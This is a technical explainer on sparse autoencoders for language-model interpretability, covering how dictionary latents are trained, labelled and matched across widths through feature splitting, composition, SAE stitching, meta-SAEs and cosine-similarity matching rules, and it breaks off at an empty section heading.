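# Matching and naming sparse dictionary features across dictionary widths and layers

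## Sparse dictionaries, their latents and their labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few active units, called latents, from a large dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, use SAEs because many latents respond to something a person can recognise, such as days of the week, idioms or percentage signs. A language model may have hundreds of dictionaries, in several sizes and at many depths, each with its own numbering of latents. Comparing two dictionaries therefore starts with finding which latents in one correspond to which in the other.

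### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls this stream a bottleneck because earlier layers can pass information to later ones only through it. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for much of this work, has twelve layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token. Google's Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token.

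The values of such a vector on a given token are the model's activations, and the place where a researcher reads them is the site. Layer numbers start at zero, and the same layer number can refer to different sites in different dictionaries. "Layer 8" in the GPT-2 Small dictionaries described below means the residual stream just before block 8, while "layer 12" in the Gemma dictionaries means the residual stream just after block 12.

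The individual numbers in these vectors are hard to interpret, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. SAEs are based on the hypothesis that meaning lies in directions in the activation space, that there are more of these directions than coordinates in the vector, and that only a few are active on any one token.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector into a list of latent activations, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation of the original vector. In the notation of Lieberum and colleagues:

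$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The list $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, one per latent, and $M$ is the width of the dictionary, usually much larger than $n$. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ hold the weights that training adjusts. Latent $i$ fires on a token when its activation $f_i(x)$ is above zero. It then adds column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, its decoder direction $d_i$, to the reconstruction, in proportion to that activation:

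$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and SAE designs differ mainly in how it does this. The oldest choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ largest values on each token. The Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$, leaves values above it unchanged, and sets values below it to zero.

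Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. In the sparsity term, $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ counts the latents that fire, and the coefficient $\lambda$ is the amount each one adds to the loss. ReLU dictionaries penalise the sum of the activations instead of the count. The sum is easier to optimise, but penalising it also pushes down the activations of latents that ought to fire strongly. The network could also lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder direction to match. Training code prevents this by holding every decoder direction at length one, and the JumpReLU dictionaries keep the same constraint. The constraint is also convenient for comparisons,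 since the dot product of two unit-length directions is their cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point the same way.

A dictionary's L0 is the average of $\lVert f(x)\rVert_0$ over many tokens. Anyone comparing dictionaries needs their width and L0 first. The table below shows how the two relate in eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries. Its first three columns come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025). The last column is L0 divided by width, the share of tokens on which an average latent fires.

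| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error | Mean firing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | 4.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 2.6% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 1.4% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 0.71% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 0.36% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 0.17% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 0.086% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 0.045% |

Width grows 128-fold from top to bottom while L0 barely changes, so an average latent in the widest dictionary fires about a hundredth as often as one in the narrowest. Some of the extra latents come from feature splitting, in which several specific latents replace one general one.

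### Why the numbers do not carry over

Latent 500 in one dictionary has no relation to latent 500 in another, because the number is only a position in a list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that reordering the rows of a trained SAE's encoder, and the columns of its decoder to match, leaves the function it computes unchanged. The sum that forms $\hat{x}$ still contains exactly the same terms, so the loss does not depend on the order. Training starts from random weights, and latent 500 is whichever latent develops from the 500th set of them.

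Two training runs can learn different latents, as well as the same latents in a different order. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of latents passed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a higher figure in 96 SAEs of width 16,384 on GPT-2, where a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They used a smaller model and a much narrower dictionary, and required only a similar decoder direction. Most of their latents reappeared in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

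This complicates any comparison across widths. If a latent in a wide dictionary has no counterpart in a narrow one, the cause may be the extra width or the random starting weights.

### From activating texts to a label

After training, an SAE's latents have numbers but no labels. People used to label them by reading the texts that activate them, but this is impractical for a dictionary of 100,000 latents, so language models now do most of the labelling. In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published an open-source version of what has become the usual pipeline. The software first runs a large body of text through the model and the SAE and records where each latent fires. It then collects passages with strong activations and marks the tokens responsible. One latent's passages had marks around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". A reader would guess that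 this latent fires on idioms. A language model makes the same sort of guess in a short phrase or a sentence, which becomes the label.

Labels depend on which passages the labeling model sees. When EleutherAI showed the model only the strongest activations, the labels were too narrow and fitted weaker activations badly. Passages from the whole range of activations gave better labels. One of the methods on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, shows the labeling model 24 tokens around each peak activation and the ten output tokens that the latent most promotes. The output tokens can reveal a pattern that is missing from the activating text. For example, EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern, but whose decoder direction promotes "her", "she" and "herself".

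The last step is to score the label, most often by detection. A language model receives the label and a mix of texts, and has to pick out the ones on which the latent fires. EleutherAI's version uses fifty activating texts per latent, five from each tenth of the activation range, and twenty random texts on which it does not fire. The older method, simulation, asks a model to predict the activation on every token, which costs far more. EleutherAI estimated a cost of about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with earlier methods, against $1,300 for its own pipeline with an open model. Detection scores run from 0 to 1. Paulo and Belrose's labels for their dictionaries of about 32,000 latents averaged 0.72, with a quarter below 0.62.

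A good label should have high recall, meaning that it covers most of the texts on which the latent fires, and high precision, meaning that it excludes the others. Detection with random texts tests recall much better than precision. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word stop". The scoring model accepts every activating text, because they all contain the word, and rejects nearly all of the twenty random texts, because hardly any contain it. The label gets a nearly perfect score even though it wrongly predicts that the latent fires on "stop sign" and "bus stop". EleutherAI acknowledged this weakness. The problem is worst with wide dictionaries, where a general label can score well on each of several latents that fire on different things.

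### Dictionaries that allow comparison

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most comparisons rely on a few public sets. The eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries in the table above give the cleanest comparison across widths. Joseph Bloom's public training log, *Jbloom's workspace*, lists the same site, text, learning rate, sparsity coefficient and seed for all eight, and 300 million training tokens each. However, they cover only one layer of a small, old model.

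Gemma Scope, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, is a much broader collection. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream at every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the variants at different L0. It includes a series for studying width, trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with widths that double from 16,384 to about 524,000 and matching sparsity coefficients. The dictionaries in this series are not perfectly matched, because the narrowest were trained on 4 billion tokens and the rest on 8 billion. The release also has dictionaries of about a million latents, but these fall outside the series because their sparsity coefficients come from a different range. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the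 collection started from the same seed, so agreement between two Gemma Scope dictionaries may partly result from that shared seed.

Google DeepMind announced the successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), on December 19, 2025. It covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both pretrained and chat versions. Every layer has dictionaries of two widths, roughly 16,000 and 262,000, each at two levels of L0. Four layers per model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of its depth, have a wider range of residual-stream dictionaries, with widths up to a million and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. A comparison across every layer can therefore use only two widths, because the other widths are available at only four layers per model. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained copies from other random seeds for one setting, which gives a way to separate seed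 effects from width effects.

The rule about numbering has two partial exceptions in this release. McDougall and colleagues started training the chat-model SAEs from the pretrained ones, so latent 500 in a chat dictionary began as latent 500 in its pretrained counterpart. They also used Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of the list of latents to reconstruct the activation without the rest. A low number may therefore indicate that a latent is general, but it still does not identify which latent in another dictionary resembles it.

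Researchers still use these sets regularly. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses the GPT-2 and Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, along with the Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) audits the public labels on Gemma Scope 2, on the grounds that practitioners work with them.

### What a Neuronpedia page offers

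Neuronpedia hosts all of these collections, and its search covers more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Readers can find each latent's page by model, dictionary and number. According to the site's guide, *SAE Features*, the page shows the texts that activate the latent most strongly, one or more labels with the name of the model that wrote them, sometimes a score, and a box for testing the latent on one's own text.

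Latent 6611 in the GPT-2 Small dictionary of width 24,576 is a representative example. Neuronpedia labels it "contrasting clauses or comparisons". It fires on 0.365% of tokens, about twice the average for that width, and the output tokens it promotes most include "conduit", "tool", "shorthand" and "gateway", which the label does not explain. The page also has a panel of the top latents by cosine similarity, the closest thing on the site to a precomputed match. For this latent, the panel's heading shows that the candidates come from the same dictionary, so a reader who wants the counterpart in a narrower or wider one has to compute it.

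Labels are a poor substitute for that computation. In one layer-7 dictionary for GPT-2 Small, latents 8179 and 6531 are both labeled "days of the week", as is latent 3356 at layer 4. A newer language model's label for latent 8179 describes repeated mentions of the word "Monday". If that is right, latent 8179 may be related to the other two but narrower, and the shared label omits this difference.

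Comparing dictionaries requires deciding which latents correspond and what should count as evidence that they do. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or always fire together and have unrelated directions. A second question is how a label should describe the difference between matched latents, so that someone who reads "Monday" also learns which more general latent it narrows.

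## What happens to a latent when the dictionary gets wider

A wider dictionary keeps some latents of a narrower one and breaks others up. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "feature splitting" for the latter in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained dictionaries of increasing width on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. In the narrowest, with 512 latents, a single latent fires on base64, a scheme that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. At 4,096 latents, three latents cover the same text. One fires more on letters and another more on digits. The third fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. At 16,384 latents, there are many more than three base64 latents.

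The split follows a difference in the model's predictions. The digit latent promotes nearly the same next tokens as the letter latent, but gives digits a much lower score. Bricken and colleagues suspect this is because the tokenizer would have merged two neighboring digits into one token, so a lone digit is rarely followed by another digit. Other splits also follow differences in predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose promotes "denominator" and "theorem", while a narrower version for machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier".

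In the narrowest of the eight GPT-2 Small dictionaries, with 768 latents, one latent fires on the names of the days of the week. The dictionary of width 49,152 has seven latents that each fire on only one day, such as "Monday" or "Tuesday", and three that fire on several days. The direction of the narrow dictionary's latent is close to the average of the single-day directions. This is roughly what minimizing the reconstruction term should produce, because a single direction used to approximate seven different vectors gives the least squared error when it is near their mean.

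### Persisting, splitting, joining and combining

Besides splitting, three things can happen when a dictionary gets wider. A latent can persist. For example, the dictionaries of width 768 and 1,536 each have a latent for the word "with", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99. The wider dictionary can also add novel latents, which carry information that the narrower one lacks. The latent for the phrase "make sure" at width 1,536 has a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the closest latents at width 768. Finally, in composition, two latents combine into one that fires where both would have fired. The usual illustration is a latent for "blue square" that replaces one for "blue" and one for "square".

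These outcomes can overlap. A "blue square" latent narrows "blue", just as "Monday" narrows the weekday latent, but it also narrows "square", so it has two parents. Bricken and colleagues found that their mathematics and physics latents both split and merged from one dictionary to the next, and concluded that the structure is more complex than a tree.

Formal definitions tend to assume something neater. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats a latent as the set of cases it covers and writes splitting as

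$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l$$

so the children $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_r$ together cover the parent $\theta$ and hardly overlap. The seven single-day latents fit this well. The three several-day latents probably do not, because each of them covers days that also have a latent of their own.

### Why the loss favors narrow and combined latents

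Leask and colleagues explain composition with a small example. Suppose a network represents pictures of three shapes in three colors. Six latents, one per color and one per shape, are enough to describe every picture, and each picture needs two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can instead give each combination its own latent, so each picture needs only one.

Both dictionaries reconstruct the pictures perfectly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity term. If the penalty is on the number of active latents, it is $2\lambda$ per picture for the six-latent dictionary and $\lambda$ for the nine-latent one. A penalty on the sum of activations gives a smaller difference. If the color and shape directions are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the six-latent dictionary's penalty is still $2\lambda$, while the single combined latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty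 of about $1.41\lambda$. Either way, the nine-latent dictionary has the lower loss, although it captures nothing more about the pictures. It needs only three extra latents here, but ten colors and ten shapes would need 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones, which is why composition is mainly a problem of wide dictionaries.

The same arithmetic works against keeping a parent next to its children. If a wide dictionary had both a general weekday latent and a "Monday" latent, every "Monday" would activate two latents. With seven single-day latents and no parent, it activates one. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the general rule for a dictionary that penalizes summed activations: at an optimum, no latent fires only while another is active. A latent for base64 and a latent for encoded text within base64 would break that rule if each fired on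 all of its cases. The disappearance of a parent from a wide dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the language model has no general concept. (Sometimes the parent survives with gaps where its children fire, which is absorption, and the question of parenthood has to deal with it.)

In Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries, the optimal solution keeps refining its categories as width grows, until every ray in the data, meaning every distinct direction in which activations point, has its own latent. Splitting therefore ends in something closer to a catalogue of the training data than to a list of concepts. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured a more attractive end point, an idealized set of "true features" that narrower dictionaries summarize. Dorrell's theory describes an ideal optimum at unrealistic widths, so it does not predict what a dictionary of 100,000 latents will contain.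 It does imply that a lower loss is not evidence of better units. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, gives an extreme example, a data distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower combined loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to measure how much of the information in a wider dictionary is new and how much is a finer version of information in a narrower one. They move latents from the wide dictionary into the narrow one and record how the reconstruction changes.

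It starts with an insertion test. The researchers take one latent $i$ from the wide dictionary and add its contribution to the narrow dictionary's output:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{narrow}} + f_i^{\text{wide}}(x)\,d_i^{\text{wide}}$$

If the average error falls, the latent has brought in something the narrow dictionary was missing, and it counts as novel. If the error rises, the narrow dictionary was already representing that information and the sum now contains it twice. Leask and colleagues call such latents reconstruction latents. (The full method also blends the constant offsets $b_{\text{dec}}$ of the two dictionaries, but these are so similar that exchanging them makes almost no difference.)

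The 768-latent dictionary lacks the "make sure" latent found in the 1,536-latent dictionary. On tokens where this latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger dictionary's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the researchers compared decoder directions instead. For each wide latent, they computed the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and any direction in the narrow dictionary. They classed the latent as novel if this fell below a threshold, which they set at 0.7 for the GPT-2 dictionaries. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents, 657 of the wide latents (43%) were novel, and 628 of these lowered the error when inserted. The rule was less reliable for the 879 latents above the threshold, of which 598 raised the error as expected but 281 lowered it. Adding all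 657 novel latents together cut the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%.

Differences in random starting weights alone do not explain why 43% of latents look novel. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with similarity above 0.7, so 6% would look novel even without a change in width. That baseline may be higher for much larger dictionaries, where Paulo and Belrose found far less agreement between random seeds.

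A short calculation suggests why the threshold falls near 0.7. Take an activation that points exactly along a wide latent's direction, with length one, and suppose that the narrow dictionary has a single related latent, at cosine $\rho$. The best it can do with that latent leaves a squared error of $1-\rho^2$. Inserting the wide latent at full strength supplies the whole vector, but the old contribution is still there as surplus, so the error becomes $\rho^2$. Insertion therefore helps when

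$$\rho^2 < 1-\rho^2, \quad \text{that is, when } \rho < \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71$$

For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that separated the two groups was only 0.4, so 0.7 does not apply to every pair of dictionaries. The calculation gives about 0.4 if three mutually perpendicular narrow latents contribute equally, though that may not be what happens in Gemma. Anyone comparing a new pair of dictionaries would need to run insertion tests to find the right threshold.

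The calculation also shows that "novel" and "child" are not opposites. Suppose a parent points along the average of $r$ children, and every two children have the same cosine $c$. Each child then has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(r-1)\,c}{r}}$$

with the parent. Two perpendicular children just clear 0.7. Seven children clear it only if $c$ is at least 0.4. So if the seven single-day directions were less alike than that, stitching would class all seven as novel, although they plainly refine the weekday latent. In a sense it would be right, since the weekday latent alone does not tell Monday from Friday. But a reader should not take "novel" to mean that the narrow dictionary had nothing on the subject.

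Reconstruction latents cannot be added to the existing ones, so Leask and colleagues swap them in. They build a graph that links a narrow latent to a wide one whenever their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected component as a whole, removing its narrow latents and adding its wide ones. In a simple split, two wide latents replace one narrow latent. Some components contain a wide latent linked to several narrow ones, and these are the candidates for composition.

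Leask and colleagues used both operations to turn the 768-latent dictionary into the 1,536-latent one, then repeated the process for 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 latents. In each phase they first added the novel latents one by one, which lowered the error and raised L0. They then swapped the groups, which lowered L0 because the wide latents describe the same information with fewer active at a time. Most swaps slightly increased the error, but on average across the whole sequence they reduced it. Swapping mostly improves sparsity, which composition can do without adding new information.

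### Taking wide latents apart

If a latent in a wide dictionary is a composition, its decoder direction should be close to a sum of simpler directions. Leask and colleagues looked for such sums with a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

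The best-known example is the latent for Albert Einstein, which decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The meta-latents of a rugby latent include sports, Ireland and words starting with "R". The latent for the Android operating system decomposes into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

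To test whether such lists are informative, the researchers gave a language model the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they described. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resemble ordinary latents from a narrow dictionary. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar one from a normal SAE of comparable width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Directions in a wide dictionary can therefore be approximated fairly well by combinations of directions from a narrow one.

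However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the remaining 45% may include much of what separates Einstein from other German-speaking physicists. The decomposition also describes a latent's direction, not which inputs make it fire. "Blue square" fires when something is both blue and square, but the Einstein latent does not fire on every famous German scientist, so its parts are better read as associations than as a definition.

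Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, tries to prevent decomposable latents from forming in the first place. He trains an SAE and a meta-SAE in alternation. The main SAE pays a penalty for every decoder direction $d_i$ that the meta-SAE can rebuild well:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat d_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction and $\sigma^2$ sets how close a reconstruction must be to incur a large penalty. On layer 20 of GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents, the best setting reduced the average strength of correlation between two latents' firing by 7.5%. Labels also improved somewhat, with the mean score rising from 0.230 to 0.248 on a test where a language model uses a label to tell genuine activating examples from altered ones, scored from −1 to 1. Squared reconstruction error rose by 9.3%.

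The most striking effect of penalizing combined latents was more splitting. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", while the penalized one had separate latents for "too hot" and "me too". This is consistent with the penalty, because the old latent grouped two senses that never occur in the same use of the word, whereas "blue square" combines two properties that do occur together. The finer latents were not always easier to label. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, and the two that replaced it scored 0.681 and 0.174.

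The penalty can also be too strong. "Monday" and "Tuesday" presumably share a weekday component, which a meta-SAE can learn once and reuse, so the penalty will push the two latents apart even though they really are similar. The strongest penalty Levinson tried increased correlations between latents and damaged reconstruction, and he offers much the same explanation.

### Alternatives or points on a range

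The seven single-day latents may be exclusive alternatives or samples of something continuous, and the difference affects how to name them. Exclusive alternatives each have their own definition, and once each has a latent, there is nothing left to split. A latent that samples a continuous range stands for a stretch of it, and the length of that stretch depends on how many other latents sample the same range.

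A lot of recent work studies the continuous case under the name of feature manifolds, which are curved, low-dimensional shapes along which a model's activations vary. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study the simplest one, a circle, in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They trained SAEs of several widths, including 4, 8 and 24 latents, on points from the circle. Each latent covered an arc of the circle rather than a separate concept. As the number of latents grew, the arcs became shorter, and the loss kept falling slightly even with dozens of latents.

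This could waste most of a wide dictionary. Michaud and colleagues assume that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, a dictionary of $N$ latents finds a number of distinct features that grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

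and the share of latents that find something new shrinks toward zero. In one simulation a single common manifold was enough for a dictionary of 100 million latents to find only 3 million features.

It is unclear whether this happens in practice. Every point on a perfect circle has the same strength, but when the same authors let the strength vary as well, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped tiling after about two latents per dimension and used the latents as coordinate axes. Heavy tiling should also leave many latents with a nearly identical neighbor. Michaud and colleagues found few of these in the Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12, and in the one dictionary they examined more closely, the nearly identical latents never fire.

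*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To decide where to break a line in text of fixed width, the model has to keep count of the characters. Ten latents represent the count. One fires between about 35 and 55 characters, the next between 45 and 65, and at most counts two are active together. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve. Although such a curve could be divided into any number of ranges, crosscoders (relatives of the SAE that read several layers at once) of three different sizes divided it in nearly the same way. The splitting that did occur followed a second variable. Of three latents for roughly the same range of counts, one fires in lines of any width, one fires more in long lines, and one fires more near the end of the line. A label that gave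 only the range of counts would be the same for all three.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can represent the days of the week as a continuous shape. The paper tests five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the activations for the days form a cycle. Moving an activation gradually from the center of the "Wednesday" tokens to the center of the "Thursday" tokens changed the model's output probabilities smoothly. The SAE latents, however, were selective for individual days. A set of seemingly separate latents can therefore cover a concept that the model represents continuously.

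Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which latents can cover a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group fires together at every point, and their relative strengths give the position. In shattering, each latent has its own region, and they almost never fire together. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant latents partly overlap. The Llama SAEs showed dilution. In tests on synthetic shapes, allowing only a few latents to be active at once gave shattering, allowing more gave capture, and allowing still more gave dilution. So changing L0 can turn overlapping children into exclusive ones without any change in width.

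To tell these cases apart, they fit a model from physics, the Ising model, to records of which latents fire. With $s_i = 1$ when latent $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ when it does not, the model gives the logarithm of the odds that latent $i$ fires, once the state of all the other latents is known:

$$\log\frac{P(s_i = 1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(s_i = -1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j \neq i} J_{ij}\,s_j\Big)$$

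The term $h_i$ accounts for how often a latent fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to fire together once the others are taken into account, and negative if they exclude each other. Capture gives positive couplings, shattering gives strongly negative ones, and dilution gives a mixture.

Negative couplings between weekday latents would not show whether the latents are pieces of a shattered circle or seven unrelated features, because a token names only one day and the latents would exclude each other either way. Measuring couplings between rare latents also takes a lot of text. At the average firing rate for width 49,152, two unrelated latents would fire together only about once in 1.3 million tokens, so finding no coincidences in a smaller sample is weak evidence that they exclude each other.

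Better evidence would come from the order of the days and the points between them. If the days lie on a dial, neighboring days should have more similar activations than distant ones, and moving from one day to the next should change the output smoothly, as it does in Llama. A list of seven should also stay at seven children in wider dictionaries, while a dial could split into more. One could also check whether the three several-day latents in GPT-2 cover neighboring days, but that would be weaker evidence, because the working week and the weekend are also runs of neighboring days.

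Decoder directions may not help much in finding the members of such a family. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperature) and tried to group the nine by manifold. Ising couplings and the rate at which one latent fires given another separated the groups well, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. The test was small, but they give a general reason for the result: latents that cover different parts of a curve need not point the same way. The graph in SAE stitching relies on this cosine similarity, so it could split the children of one parent across several groups or class them as novel.

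## Matching latents by their decoder directions

Decoder directions can miss members of a family, but most comparisons still start with them because they need only the weights of the two dictionaries. Nobody has to run the language model or collect any text. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors once both are scaled to length one. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, and 0.9 is about 26 degrees. The square is also informative: at a cosine of 0.7, one direction accounts for only 49% of the other's squared length. Both dictionaries should come from the same site, because a direction can mean something different elsewhere in the model. (A method called SAE Match nevertheless applies the same idea to neighboring layers.)

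Even unrelated dictionaries give some positive cosines, because the search picks the best of many candidates. Among $M$ random directions in $n$ dimensions, the highest cosine with any given vector is typically a little below $\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$, which is about 0.17 for the GPT-2 Small dictionary of width 49,152 and 0.09 for a Gemma 2 2B dictionary of width 16,384. Real directions are not spread out evenly, so the highest cosine expected by chance is probably larger. A cosine of 0.3 in these models is still unlikely to be chance, but it is far too low to show that two latents are the same.

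### Three matching rules

The simplest rule takes each latent's nearest neighbor, which is the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine. For latent $i$ of dictionary $A$, the match in dictionary $B$ is

$$m(i) = \arg\max_j \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B)$$

Every latent gets exactly one match, several latents can share a match, and the result depends on which dictionary the search starts from.

A threshold rule keeps every neighbor whose cosine reaches some value $\tau$:

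$$N_\tau(i) = \{\,j : \cos(d_i^A, d_j^B) \ge \tau\,\}$$

A latent can then have several matches or none. SAE stitching builds its graph this way.

One-to-one assignment lets no two latents share a partner, and chooses the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \sum_i \cos\big(d_i^A, d_{\pi(i)}^B\big)$$

There are far too many pairings to try them all, but the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, efficiently finds the one with the highest total cosine similarity. That pairing sometimes matches a latent with a candidate other than its most similar one. Suppose latent A has cosines of 0.9 with candidate X and 0.7 with candidate Y, while latent B has cosines of 0.8 with X and 0.1 with Y. The algorithm matches A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.5, even though A and X are the most similar pair, because matching A with X would leave B with Y and bring the total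 to only 1.0.

One-to-one matching makes sense for two dictionaries of equal width that may be reorderings of each other, but it cannot represent one latent splitting into several. If a narrow dictionary has one weekday latent and a wide one has seven single-day latents, the weekday latent can match only one of the seven. The other six end up with unrelated partners or none. Between dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents, half of the wide latents have no partner, whatever they represent.

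### A split and a composition in three dimensions

Take a narrow dictionary with two latents, P = (1, 0, 0) and Q = (0, 0, 1), and a wide one with three. A = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and B = (0.8, −0.6, 0) are children of P. C = (0.71, 0, 0.71) is a composition of P and Q. The cosines between the two dictionaries are:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The two child latents have a cosine of only 0.28 with each other ($0.8^2 - 0.6^2$), so a search for near-duplicates within the wide dictionary would not show that they share a parent.

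A nearest-neighbor search from the narrow dictionary links P to only one of its children, A or B. A search from the wide dictionary recovers the split by linking both A and B to P, but it links C to only one of its two parents. One-to-one assignment pairs P with either A or B and Q with C, leaving P's other child unmatched. A threshold of 0.7 finds all four true links.

Even then, the cosines alone don't show whether a link comes from splitting or composition. C's cosine of 0.71 with P is what a child of P would have if P had split into two perpendicular children. C is recognizable as a composition only because its cosine with Q is equally high. If the narrow dictionary lacked Q, C would look like a third child of P. Compositions of more than two concepts are harder to detect, because a latent that combines three perpendicular parents equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, and a threshold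 of 0.7 would link it to none of them.

A search from wide to narrow also always returns a match. Suppose the wide dictionary had a fourth latent with a cosine of 0.28 to P and 0 to Q. About 92% of its squared length lies outside the span of P and Q, yet its nearest neighbor is P. A diagram that draws an arrow from every wide latent to its nearest narrow one therefore gives every wide latent a parent, including those with no close match.

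### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

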